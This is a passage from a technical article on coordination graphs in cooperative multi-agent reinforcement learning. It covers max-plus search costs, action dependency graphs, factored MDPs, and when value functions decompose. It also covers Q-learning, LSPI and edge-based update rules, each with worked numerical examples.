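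Even the densest of these graphs had only about a third of the possible edges. Yang and colleagues tested max-sum on complete graphs with random payoffs, and found that as they added agents, it selected the best joint action less often and lost more value relative to the optimum. By contrast, *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports near-optimal joint actions on complete graphs of up to ten agents after ten damped rounds. But its task is to cover landmarks without colliding, and the penalties for collisions are weak compared with the rewards for reaching landmarks. The search is probably easier when interactions between agents matter so little than when payoffs are random.

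A poor search also harms learning by making the learning targets too low and, as Yang and colleagues point out, leading the team to gather experience from bad joint actions. The errors can build up over time. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case error bound that divides the max-sum error by $1-\gamma$, which multiplies it by 100 at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. The max-sum error is zero on trees.

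The main attraction of max-plus is its low cost. For their deep coordination graphs, which learn the payoff functions with neural networks, Böhmer and colleagues give the cost of choosing a joint action as

$$O\big(k\,m\,(n+m)\,|E|\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of message rounds, $m$ the number of actions per agent, $n$ the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of edges. For eight agents with six actions, all 28 edges and ten rounds, the expression comes to 23,520, compared with 1,679,616 joint actions. The O-notation omits constant factors, so the comparison is only rough. The important difference is that the cost of max-plus grows polynomially with the number of agents and the cost of a full search grows exponentially.

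### Choosing in sequence

*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to avoid message passing when the team acts. The agents choose in a fixed order, and each agent's policy depends on the state and on the actions of some of the earlier agents. In an *action dependency graph*, an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second agent's policy depends on the first agent's action. The arrows cannot form a loop, because every agent in the loop would have to wait for another to choose first.

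In the paper's example, the line of three agents can get stuck with everyone choosing 1, a joint action worth 1.2, although everyone choosing 0 is worth 2. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. If agent 1 switches to 0, the others follow and the value rises to 2. If instead agents 1 and 3 choose independently and agent 2 responds to both, the team can stay at 1.2. When agent 1 or agent 3 switches to 0, agent 2 follows but the agent at the other end stays at 1, so neither gains by switching alone.

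A theorem in the paper states which arrows are sufficient. Number the agents in the order in which they choose. Let $N_d(i)$ be the set of agents whose actions agent $i$ takes into account, and let $N_c(S)$ be the agents outside a group $S$ that have a neighbour in it in the coordination graph. The condition is

$$N_d(i)=N_c(\{i,i+1,\dots,n\})\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Each agent must take account of every agent that chooses before it and shares an edge with it or with any agent that chooses after it. If every agent does this, a policy is globally optimal when no agent can improve its response to any combination of the earlier actions it takes into account. The theorem assumes that the coordination graph represents the policy's value function exactly and that every agent observes the full state.

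The paper builds an action dependency graph from a coordination graph with a greedy algorithm that fills in the order in which agents choose, from last to first. At each step it picks the agent that leaves the group of late choosers with the fewest neighbours outside the group. It then draws the arrows that the condition requires. On the loop of four agents, one possible result is that agent 1 chooses first, agent 2 responds to agent 1, agent 3 to agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 to agents 2 and 3. The best-reply tables from variable elimination have the same dependencies. Finding the order that needs the fewest dependencies is NP-complete, as it is for elimination orders.

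Choosing in sequence therefore moves the difficulty from acting to learning. Each agent compares only its own actions when it acts, but it must have learned a good response to every combination of earlier agents' actions it may face. On a complete coordination graph, each agent must account for all earlier agents, so the last of eight agents with six actions each needs a response to each of 279,936 combinations in every state. A neural network can generalise across these combinations, but the guarantee of optimality no longer applies.

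The paper's experiments began with one-step games on star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, with payoffs designed to create several local optima. Agents with the sparse dependencies given by the condition reached the global optimum. Agents that took account of everyone before them also reached it, but needed more time per learning step. Agents that chose independently often got stuck in a local optimum.

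The gains were smaller in a simulation of nine traffic signals, where each signal observed only its own intersection. The paper added action dependencies to two established methods, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX combines per-agent values through a function that never decreases when any of them increases, while MAPPO trains policies directly. Both methods learned faster with the dependencies but ended up only marginally better. The paper suggests that the limited observations kept the agents from making full use of one another's actions.

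On a very hard StarCraft II combat scenario, QMIX did better with sparse dependencies than without any, and worse with dense ones, possibly because these require more training data. The sparse version also outperformed a deep coordination graph with the same edges. The paper suggests that the deep coordination graph may have done worse because max-plus becomes less accurate as edges are removed, but Kok and Vlassis found that it became less accurate as edges were added. A more likely explanation is that the coordination graph, which the researchers made up for this scenario, left out important interactions.

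## Does knowing who interacts tell you how the value function splits?

Knowing which agents interact only partly tells you how the value function splits. For a single decision, the local functions are the terms of the reward, so knowing which agents share a reward gives the coordination graph directly. Over many steps, the value of a joint action also includes the reward the team can collect later, and this future value can link agents that share no reward and never affect each other. Guestrin and colleagues therefore used an approximation in their 2001 planning method, which assumes a fully known model. They chose the form of the value function first, and the coordination graph followed from that choice.

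### Factored MDPs and basis functions

A *factored MDP* describes each state by the values of several variables, $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The next value of each variable depends directly on only a few current variables and actions, which are its *parents*. The transition probability is then a product of small terms,

$$P(\mathbf{x}'\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})=\prod_i P\big(x_i'\mid \text{parents of } x_i'\big),$$

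and the reward is a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables and actions.

The standard example is a computer network in which a failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, give these probabilities for a one-way ring, where machine $i-1$ affects machine $i$:

| Machine $i-1$ now | Machine $i$ now | Probability that machine $i$ works at the next step |
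|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 |
| failed | working | 0.475 |
| working | failed | 0.0475 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 |

Rebooting a machine raises its probability of working to 1. Thirty machines have over a billion states, yet the model needs only this small table for each machine. In this version a single administrator chooses which machine to reboot, but suppose each machine has its own agent, as in the 2001 paper.

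The value function is harder to write down. Let $V(\mathbf{x})$ be the expected discounted reward from state $\mathbf{x}$ onwards. Guestrin and colleagues approximate it by

$$V(\mathbf{x})\approx\sum_j w_j h_j(\mathbf{x}),$$

where each *basis function* $h_j$ depends on only a few variables. The designer picks the basis functions and the planner computes the weights $w_j$. In the ring, for example, $h_i$ could be 1 if machine $i$ works and 0 if it has failed.

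### Backprojection

To compare joint actions, the team needs the expected value of the next state. With 30 machines, this is an average over a billion possible states. But the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the planner can treat each basis function separately:

$$g_j(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})=\sum_{\mathbf{x}'}P(\mathbf{x}'\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})\,h_j(\mathbf{x}').$$

The function $h_j$ depends on only a few next-step variables. The probabilities of the others sum to 1 and drop out, so the result depends only on the parents of the variables in $h_j$. This step, called *backprojection*, turns $h_j$ into a function of a few current variables and actions. If $h_i$ indicates whether machine $i$ works, then $g_i$ is the table above together with the reboot rule, and its scope is $x_{i-1}$, $x_i$ and $a_i$.

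Adding the rewards gives local functions of the kind that variable elimination needs:

$$Q(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_j r_j(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})+\gamma\sum_j w_j g_j(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}).$$

With one basis function per machine, every $g_i$ depends on only one action. If the rewards don't link actions either, the coordination graph has no edges, and each agent can decide alone once it sees the relevant machines. Adding a basis function that is 1 if machines $i$ and $i+1$ both work puts an edge between the two agents, because its backprojection depends on both $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$. If all the machines work now, both will work at the next step with probability $0.95^2=0.9025$ if neither agent reboots its machine, 0.95 if one does, and 1 if both do. Rebooting machine $i$ adds 0.0475 to this probability if agent $i+1$ does nothing and 0.05 if agent $i+1$ also reboots, so the effects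 of the two actions aren't additive.

The same computer network can thus produce a coordination graph with no edges or a ring of edges, depending on the basis functions. In either case, variable elimination finds the best joint action for the approximate value function. How good that action actually is depends on how suitable the designer's basis functions are.

### One linear program for every state and joint action

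The planner finds the weights with a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The exact version treats the value of each state as an unknown and minimises a weighted sum of these values, subject to

$$V(\mathbf{x})\ge R(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})+\gamma\sum_{\mathbf{x}'}P(\mathbf{x}'\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})V(\mathbf{x}')\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{x}\text{ and }\mathbf{a}.$$

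The smallest values that satisfy all these inequalities are the optimal ones. Replacing $V$ with the weighted basis functions leaves only a few unknowns, but there is still one inequality for every combination of state and joint action. In the 2001 experiments, each machine had nine states (three levels of health and three of workload) and its agent had two actions, so thirty machines gave $18^{30}$ inequalities, or about $4.6\times10^{37}$.

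All of them hold if the most demanding one does, so a single condition can replace them:

$$0\ge\max_{\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}}\Big[R(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})+\sum_j w_j\big(\gamma g_j(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})-h_j(\mathbf{x})\big)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is a sum of functions with small scopes. Variable elimination could maximise it, removing state variables in the same way as actions, except that the weights are still unknown. The planner therefore makes each entry of each intermediate table an extra unknown in the linear program, and replaces each maximisation with several inequalities. In the loop of four agents from the earlier section, the entry $e_4(0,1)$ would become an unknown $u$ with

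$$u\ge Q_2(0,0)+Q_4(1,0),\qquad u\ge Q_2(0,1)+Q_4(1,1).$$

There is one inequality for each action of agent 4, and a final inequality requires the last unknown to be at most 0. $u$ may be above the true maximum, but this only makes the final inequality harder to satisfy. Since $u$ can also equal the maximum, the compact program allows exactly the same weights as the original.

For a ring of 30 two-valued variables, with one function for each neighbouring pair, this replaces over a billion inequalities with 231, plus 120 equations that define the original table entries. In general, the program's size grows exponentially with the induced width of a graph that contains both the state variables and the agents. Planning can therefore require too much computation even when the coordination graph is sparse.

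Guestrin and colleagues tested the method on networks of several shapes, with up to 30 agents, more than $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions. For each network shape and type of basis function, the running time grew linearly with the number of agents, because the induced width stayed the same as the network grew. The exception was a ring of rings with basis functions for pairs of neighbours, whose induced width was too large for the method. The policies came close to a loose upper bound on the best possible value, and outperformed methods in which agents share rewards or values with their neighbours. The policies also made sense. In a star-shaped network, the agents rebooted a faulty central server even while it was busy, but let a faulty outer machine finish its work before rebooting it.

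Good results on these networks don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* says that the linear program offers no general guarantee about the resulting policy. The article also develops a second planner, which alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving the policy. If it settles on a final policy, the loss compared with the optimum is at most

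$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest one-step error in the approximate value of that policy. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is $38\beta$. The planner can calculate $\beta$ only after it has finished, but a large value warns the designer that the basis functions may be inadequate.

### A two-step example

A designer cannot always avoid choosing basis functions by deriving the local functions from the rewards, as a problem with three agents shows. At the first step, agents 1 and 3 each set a bit to 0 or 1, and the team earns nothing. At the second step, agent 2 sees both bits and sets its own. The team earns 1 if agent 2's bit matches agent 1's, and another 1 if it matches agent 3's.

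The rewards give the edges 1–2 and 2–3. The dynamics add no edge, since each bit depends only on the agent that sets it. Agent 2 can match both bits if they are equal, but only one of them if they differ:

| $a_1,a_3$ | Best reward at step two | Value at step one |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | $2\gamma$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $\gamma$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $\gamma$ |
| 1, 1 | 2 | $2\gamma$ |

The optimal first-step value is therefore

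$$Q^*(a_1,a_3)=\gamma\,\big(1+[a_1=a_3]\big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two actions are equal and 0 otherwise. No sum $f_1(a_1)+f_3(a_3)$ can equal this. In any such sum, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but here the totals are $4\gamma$ and $2\gamma$. The first-step value function needs an edge between agents 1 and 3, although they share no reward and neither affects the other's bit.

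The edge appears for the same reason that variable elimination adds edges. Finding the best reward at step two requires maximising over agent 2's action, which connects agent 2's neighbours. An optimal value function contains such a maximisation for every future step, so each step can add more edges.

The new functions can also involve more than two agents. Suppose four agents each set a bit in the first step, and agent 2 then picks a value and earns 1 for each bit it matches. The reward graph is a star, which variable elimination handles easily. The best reward is 4, 3 or 2, the size of the larger group of equal bits. It totals 20 over the eight combinations with an even number of ones and 24 over the eight with an odd number. The two totals would be equal for any function that ignores at least one of the four bits, and so for any sum of such functions. The first-step value therefore needs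 a function of all four actions.

In larger problems, effects also spread through the dynamics. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* gives the example of a factory in which each production cell depends directly only on its neighbours, but an early cell that makes faulty parts can eventually affect the whole line. According to Guestrin, all the variables in a factored MDP usually become correlated in the long term.

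In the worst case, no compact form represents the value function accurately. Allender, Arora and colleagues, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, constructed factored MDPs with two actions, a bounded number of parents per variable and a reward that depends on a single variable. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no policy of polynomial size comes within a polynomial factor of the optimal reward on all of them. An accurate sum of small functions would yield such a policy through backprojection, so some of these problems have no accurate sum. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a broad class of MDPs, small constant-depth circuits can represent the model, but constant-depth circuits for the optimal Q-function must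 be exponentially large. Both results concern specially constructed problems with one decision-maker. They rule out a general guarantee, but a sum of small functions may still work well in a typical traffic or computer network.

### When the split is exact

If the team makes only one decision, the joint value function is the reward, and it splits exactly as the reward does. The same is true of the last step of a longer problem. (Whether pairs of agents are enough to express a one-step reward is a separate matter.)

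A longer problem also splits exactly if the agents follow fixed policies and three conditions hold. The reward must be a sum over groups of agents, each agent's next state must depend only on its own state and action, and each agent must choose its action from its own state alone. The future of a group then depends only on the states of its members, so

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_C V_C^\pi(s_C),$$

where $\pi$ is the fixed joint policy and $s_C$ contains the states of the agents in group $C$. The Q-function splits over the same groups. In the two-step example, if agent 2 always picks 0, the team earns $[x_1=0]+[x_3=0]$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are the bits, and agents 1 and 3 need no edge.

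The last condition matters even without optimisation. If agent 2 always copies agent 1's bit, its policy is fixed but not local. The team then earns $1+[x_1=x_3]$, which restores the edge between agents 1 and 3.

Optimising breaks the split because the best action of an agent in two groups depends on the states of both. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015) explain in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* that when agents observe the full state, each can use it to predict what the others will do, so its best action, and therefore the value function, depends on the whole state. Restricting agents to local information restores the split in some models, but it can reduce reward. In the example, if the two bits were set at random, agent 2 would earn 1 on average if it saw neither bit and 1.5 if it saw both.

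Scharpff and colleagues split the total reward of each sequence of states and actions instead of the optimal value function. This total is always a sum of local terms, whatever policy produced the sequence. Their planner stores these terms and uses them to calculate upper and lower bounds on the value of partly specified policies, which lets it discard bad policies early. They tested it on road maintenance, where contractors pay a joint fine for works that disrupt traffic together. Once two contractors have finished all the jobs that could interfere, they no longer interact, and the planner can treat them separately. The planner found optimal policies for problems that earlier methods could not solve.

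### When coupled agents still have separate values

Independent agents are not the only ones whose values separate completely. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, study when the value of a fixed policy is a sum of one function per agent, each depending on that agent's own state and action. They assume that each agent has its own reward. For two agents A and B, let $P_{AB}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between their joint states and actions under the policy. The value splits exactly for every choice of the individual rewards if and only if

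$$P_{AB}=\sum_j c_j\,P_A^{(j)}\otimes P_B^{(j)},\qquad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

Each term describes two agents that move independently, and the weights $c_j$ may be negative. For example, suppose a ride-hailing platform assigns every order to one of two drivers by coin toss. Exactly one driver is active at any time, so their actions are tightly linked. But neither driver's chance of getting an order depends on the other's position, so the values separate. They generally would not if the platform assigned each order to the closer driver.

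When the condition fails, Chen and Peng measure how far $P_{AB}$ is from the nearest matrix that satisfies it. Calling this distance $E$, they show that the error of the split is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A+r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the largest rewards of the two agents. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.95$, rewards of at most 1 and $E=0.01$, it allows an error of 30.4, although the total value itself cannot exceed 40.

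A more useful result applies to index policies, which give each agent a priority based on its own state and activate the agents with the highest priorities. For $N$ agents, the total error grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so if the total value grows in proportion to $N$, the relative error shrinks as the team gets larger. This may help explain why adding up individual drivers' values has worked for ride-hailing companies.

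### What happens when each pair optimises separately

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the split of the value function that is exact for fixed local policies to search for better policies. It assumes independent transitions and rewards that sum over pairs of agents. Each pair has its own Q-function, whose learning target uses the best next actions for that pair alone.

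In the two-step example, this gives the wrong answer. The value function for pair 1–2 assumes that agent 2 will match agent 1, and the one for pair 2–3 assumes that it will match agent 3. Each function gives a first-step value of $\gamma$ whatever the bits are, so the total is always $2\gamma$, which is too high by $\gamma$ when the bits differ. Agents 1 and 3 therefore have no reason to choose the same bit. If they break the tie at random, the team gets $1.5\gamma$ on average instead of $2\gamma$. Even an exact search cannot fix this at the first step, because the functions it maximises don't reflect whether the bits match.

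The paper proves that the split is exact when no agent belongs to more than one group. For overlapping groups, its error bound includes a term $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\beta$ here is the error caused by the split. Other terms account for errors from the max-sum search, limited data and the neural network. According to the paper, $\beta$ should be small on its landmark task, where the collision penalties are weak.

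The method's other purpose is to handle constraints, such as a limit on collisions. Each pair has one Q-function for the main task and another for the constraint, and the agents maximise

$$Q_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,Q_{\text{constraint}}.$$

Suppose one action scores 10 on the task and −5 on the constraint, and another scores 9 and −1. With $\lambda=0$ the first is better, but with $\lambda=0.5$ the second is better, 8.5 to 7.5. The designer can change $\lambda$ after training to get different trade-offs between performance and safety from one trained model.

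In tests with three agents, moderate values of $\lambda$ gave 70–82% coverage of the landmarks at 93–99% safety. At any level of safety, the method matched or exceeded the coverage of five other methods, including QMIX and deep coordination graphs. With ten agents, though, MAPPO came close at some settings. Very large values of $\lambda$ were counterproductive because agents that swerved to avoid one collision sometimes caused another.

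These results are weak evidence that the value function splits over pairs. The task reward for a pair measures how much its two agents add to the team's coverage, which depends on where all the other agents are. The assumption about rewards therefore doesn't strictly hold in the experiments, but the method still worked.

### Tracing the dependencies backwards

If you know what each agent observes as well as who interacts, you can still determine the exact scope of each agent's value function for a given policy. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use three graphs, which record whose state and action affect whose next state, who observes whom, and who affects whose reward. They combine these into a Bayesian network that covers all time steps. To find the scope of agent $i$'s value, they trace the arrows backwards from each of its future rewards.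 A reward leads to the agents that affect it, their actions lead to the agents they observe, and their states lead to the agents that influenced them one step earlier. These agents form the *value dependency set*, and Syed and Bai prove that agent $i$'s Q-function depends only on their states and actions.

In the two-step example, tracing the reward for matching agent 1 leads back to agent 2's action. If agent 2 observes both bits, the trace continues from its action to agent 3, so the scope contains agents 1 and 3 together. If agent 2 observes neither bit, the trace never reaches agent 3.

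The sets can be large even when all three graphs are sparse. Suppose the agents form a chain in which each one affects the next agent's state and observes that state. Influence then travels down the chain through the dynamics and back up through the observations, so every agent's value depends on the whole team. In such cases, Syed and Bai trace back only a limited number of steps.

They used the sets to train policies for sharing stock between warehouses and for controlling temperatures in a building. During training, each agent had a *critic*, a value function that serves only to improve the policies. The average total rewards over 15 runs were as follows, with values closer to zero being better:

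| Critic | 9 warehouses | 40 warehouses | 40 temperature zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dependency sets | −0.35 | −13.68 | −160.86 |
| Shortened dependency sets | −0.356 | −13.73 | −174.43 |
| Sum over all pairs | not tested | −15.13 | −356.47 |
| Sum over single agents | not tested | −14.72 | −462.66 |
| Whole team as input (better of MADDPG and MATD3) | −0.417 | −17.62 | −1160 |

The dependency sets did best on every task, but smaller scopes cannot explain all of their lead. With 40 warehouses, the exact sets contained the whole team, so their critics had no fewer inputs than those in the last row. The exact sets' lead there probably comes from learning a separate value for each agent's reward. The clearest evidence that smaller scopes help comes from a test with nine warehouses. When Syed and Bai gave the same algorithm critics that took in the whole team, its final reward fell from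 −0.244 to −0.777. Using the method requires knowing the interactions in advance and observing each agent's reward separately, and many teams can do neither.

### How quickly distant influence fades

Ignoring distant agents is safe if they have little effect on an agent's value. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) calls the relevant condition *exponential decay*. Suppose two situations are identical for all agents within $\kappa$ edges of agent $i$ but may differ everywhere else. The condition requires agent $i$'s Q-values in the two situations to differ by at most

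$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1},$$

for some constant $c$ and some $\rho<1$. A function that looks only at agents within $\kappa$ edges is then a good approximation of the full one.

Discounting alone guarantees some decay. If influence crosses at most one edge per step, agents more than $\kappa$ edges away cannot affect agent $i$'s reward until step $\kappa+1$. With rewards between 0 and $\bar r$, the discounted rewards from that step onwards sum to at most $\gamma^{\kappa+1}\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves that the condition holds with $c=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho=\gamma$ when each agent's policy uses only its own state and those of its neighbours.

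This guarantee is weak when the discount factor is close to 1. At 0.95, agents more than 10 edges away could still account for up to 57% of the largest possible value, and reducing this to 1% would mean including every agent within 89 edges. Influence often declines faster than discounting alone ensures, for instance when the effect of earlier states fades quickly. Syed and Bai's shortened sets, built by tracing back only two steps, did well. Problems that maximise average reward have no discounting, but *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that a large class of them also has exponential decay.

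Scopes can be large even with a short cut-off. In a square grid, 13 agents lie within two edges of an interior agent, including itself. If each has six actions, they have about 13 billion joint actions. That is too many for a table, but a neural network can take all 13 agents' actions as input.

Most of these results describe the value of a given policy, but the best policy may require information from distant agents. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the decay condition to policies, so that an agent's action depends less on the states of more distant agents. Under this condition, it bounds how far the team's value falls below that of the best centralised policy when each agent uses only the states of agents within $\kappa$ edges.

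## How are the local functions learned from experience?

The planner in the previous section needs a complete model of the environment, which most teams don't have. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr kept the coordination graph but dropped the model. A designer still decides which actions and state variables enter each local function, but the agents learn the values from experience. Later methods also learn the values from experience, but they changed how the reward is used to update the local functions, or replaced tables with neural networks.

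### One error for the whole team

Suppose each local function $Q_j$ has its own weights $w_j$, which may be the entries of a table or the parameters of a neural network. The joint value is

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a};w)=\sum_j Q_j(s,\mathbf{a};w_j),$$

where each $Q_j$ uses only the state variables and actions in its scope. After the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, the temporal-difference error is

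$$\Delta=r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q(s',\mathbf{a}';w)-Q(s,\mathbf{a};w).$$

Variable elimination finds the maximum over all joint actions without trying each one. The same search gives the greedy joint action for $s'$, so the team needs only one search per time step. To calculate $Q(s,\mathbf{a};w)$, the agents fix the actions they took and add up their local values by passing messages. The state variables can be continuous, because the agents fill in the variables' current values before the search.

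Q-learning with a parameterised value function moves the weights along the gradient:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\Delta\,\nabla_w Q(s,\mathbf{a};w).$$

The joint value is a sum, and no two local functions share weights. The derivative with respect to $w_j$ therefore involves only $Q_j$, and the update separates into one rule per function:

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\alpha\,\Delta\,\nabla_{w_j}Q_j(s,\mathbf{a};w_j).$$

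The 2002 paper misprints this rule by putting the joint value in place of the first $w_j$ on the right-hand side. Guestrin's 2003 thesis has the correct version.

Once each agent has $\Delta$, it can update its own weights without information about the form of the other agents' functions. One agent could use a neural network and another a table. The weights are not guaranteed to converge, as with most forms of Q-learning that use function approximation.

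If each local function is stored as a table, the gradient is 1 for the entry the team used and 0 for all others, so each function changes one entry by $\alpha\Delta$. In the loop of four agents from the earlier sections, the joint action $(0,0,1,0)$ has an estimated value of 6. If the latest step gives a target of 11, the error is 5. With $\alpha=0.1$, the four entries used each rise by 0.5, so the estimate rises to 8, which closes 40% of the gap even though the learning rate is only 10%.

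In larger teams, this can make learning unstable. With 12 local functions and a learning rate of 0.2, each update moves the total by 2.4 times the error. An estimate that is 10 too low becomes 14 too high, and if the team repeats the same joint action, the next update leaves it 19.6 too low. Kok and Vlassis used these settings in a test with 12 agents, and the values grew so large that the agents behaved randomly. They attribute this to the rule passing the full team reward to every function. But a learning rate below $2/12$, or about 0.17, would have prevented this kind of divergence, so the learning rate may explain much of the failure.

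### Learning from stored experience

Guestrin and colleagues also adapted *least-squares policy iteration* (LSPI), which needs no learning rate. It writes the joint value as $\sum_k w_k\phi_k(s,\mathbf{a})$, where each $\phi_k$ is a fixed basis function with a small scope. The learner first collects a set of samples $(s,\mathbf{a},r,s')$. For every sample, variable elimination then finds the joint action $\mathbf{a}'$ that is best in $s'$ under the current weights. With the basis functions stacked in a vector $\phi$, the learner computes

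$$C=\sum\phi(s,\mathbf{a})\big[\phi(s,\mathbf{a})-\gamma\,\phi(s',\mathbf{a}')\big]^{\top},\qquad b=\sum r\,\phi(s,\mathbf{a}),$$

where the sums run over the samples, and solves $Cw=b$ for the new weights. At the solution, the temporal-difference errors sum to zero when weighted by any one of the basis functions. The new weights may favour different joint actions, so the learner repeats the procedure until they hardly change.

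The size of $C$ depends on the number of basis functions, not on the number of joint actions. A ring of eight agents with six actions each needs 288 basis functions to have one per table entry, which gives $C$ 82,944 entries. The same samples also remain useful as the policy changes, because the recorded reward and next state don't depend on what the team does later. If the team would now act differently in $s'$, only $\mathbf{a}'$ changes.

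The drawback is that learning is centralised, because it requires collecting the values of every agent's basis functions in one place for every sample. The agents can still use the learned functions to choose actions by passing messages. In the symposium version of the 2002 paper, Guestrin and colleagues reported good policies from LSPI but had not yet tested the Q-learning rule.

Their last version adjusts the policy directly. It turns the joint value into a random policy in which the probability of a joint action is

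$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\mathbf{a})/T}}{\sum_{\mathbf{b}}e^{Q(s,\mathbf{b})/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. With $T=1$, a joint action worth 8 is about 7.4 times as likely as one worth 6. The denominator is a sum over every joint action. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the agents can compute it by summing over one agent's actions at a time, much as variable elimination maximises over them.

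The learner then uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes joint actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The local functions now describe the policy instead of estimating values. Because the gradient estimates are noisy and the search can stop at a local optimum, starting from weights learned by Q-learning or LSPI helps.

### Using each agent's own reward

A single error for the whole team doesn't show which agents caused it. Suppose one agent earns 10 and another loses 10 in the same step, so the team reward is 0. If the estimates also predict 0, the agents' local values don't change, even if both are wrong. *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning* (Kok and Vlassis, 2004) avoids this by assuming that each agent $i$ receives its own reward $R_i$ and that the team reward is the sum of these.

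The maximum in the Q-learning target doesn't split into separate maxima for the agents. But once variable elimination has found the best next joint action $\mathbf{a}^*$, the value of that joint action does split, because it is a sum of local values. Each agent can therefore use the update

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})\leftarrow Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})+\alpha\big[R_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}^*)-Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})\big].$$

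Adding these updates over all agents gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the joint value. That value moves by a fraction $\alpha$ of the team error however many agents there are, so the overshoot described above doesn't occur.

The term $Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}^*)$ may be lower than the best value agent $i$ could get on its own, because $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the best choice for the team. In the two-step example from the previous section, the first-step targets therefore correctly add up to $\gamma$ when the bits of agents 1 and 3 differ. If each pair optimised separately, they would add up to $2\gamma$.

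In the 2004 paper, the local functions consist of *value rules*. A rule adds a number to the team's value when certain conditions on the state and actions hold, and the agents whose actions it mentions each count an equal share of it. For example, suppose a rule worth 6 involves agents 2 and 3, so each counts 3. Agent 2 receives a reward of 1 and has a local value of 2 in the next state, while agent 3 receives 0 and has a local value of 5. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no other rules in play, their errors are

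$$1+0.9\times2-3=-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+0.9\times5-3=1.5.$$

The rule's value changes by $\alpha$ times the sum of these errors, so with $\alpha=0.1$ it rises to 6.13.

Value rules save space when agents need to coordinate in only some states. In a task where two predators chase one prey, Kok and Vlassis wrote joint-action rules only for states where the predators were close to each other or both close to the prey. This took 32,190 values, compared with 242,550 for a table of every state and joint action.

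### Tables for agents or for edges

In their 2006 article, Kok and Vlassis compare two ways of storing the local functions. The agent-based version gives each agent a table over its own action and those of all its neighbours, and uses the update above. These tables grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. The edge-based version has one table $Q_{ij}$ for each pair of connected agents. In problems with 12 agents and four actions each, the average numbers of values were:

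| Average neighbours per agent | Agent-based | Edge-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 528 | 152 |
| 4 to 5 | 33,792 | 440 |

Learning edge tables is harder because the rewards belong to agents. If an agent has several neighbours, its reward doesn't reveal which interaction produced it. Kok and Vlassis divide each agent's reward equally among its edges. Writing $d_i$ for the number of neighbours of agent $i$, their *edge-based update* is

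$$Q_{ij}\leftarrow Q_{ij}+\alpha\left[\frac{R_i}{d_i}+\frac{R_j}{d_j}+\gamma\,Q_{ij}(s',a_i^*,a_j^*)-Q_{ij}\right].$$

Their alternative calculates an error for each agent before dividing anything. It defines the value of agent $i$ as half the total on its edges, $Q_i=\tfrac12\sum_j Q_{ij}$, because each edge has two agents. The *agent-based update* for edge tables is then

$$Q_{ij}\leftarrow Q_{ij}+\alpha\sum_{k\in\{i,j\}}\frac{R_k+\gamma\,Q_k(s',\mathbf{a}^*)-Q_k(s,\mathbf{a})}{d_k}.$$

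To see the difference, take three agents in a line who make a single decision, so there is no next state. They receive rewards of 3, 4 and 1. The current estimates for their actions are 2 on edge 1–2 and 6 on edge 2–3, which gives agents 1, 2 and 3 values of 1, 4 and 3. With $\alpha=0.1$, the rules give:

| Rule | New value on edge 1–2 | New value on edge 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Team error only | 2 | 6 |
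| Edge-based update | $2+0.1\,(3+2-2)=2.3$ | $6+0.1\,(2+1-6)=5.7$ |
| Agent-based update | $2+0.1\,(2+0)=2.2$ | $6+0.1\,(0-2)=5.8$ |

The total estimate of 8 already equals the team reward, so the team error is zero and the first rule changes nothing. The other two rules use the individual rewards to move value from edge 2–3 to edge 1–2.

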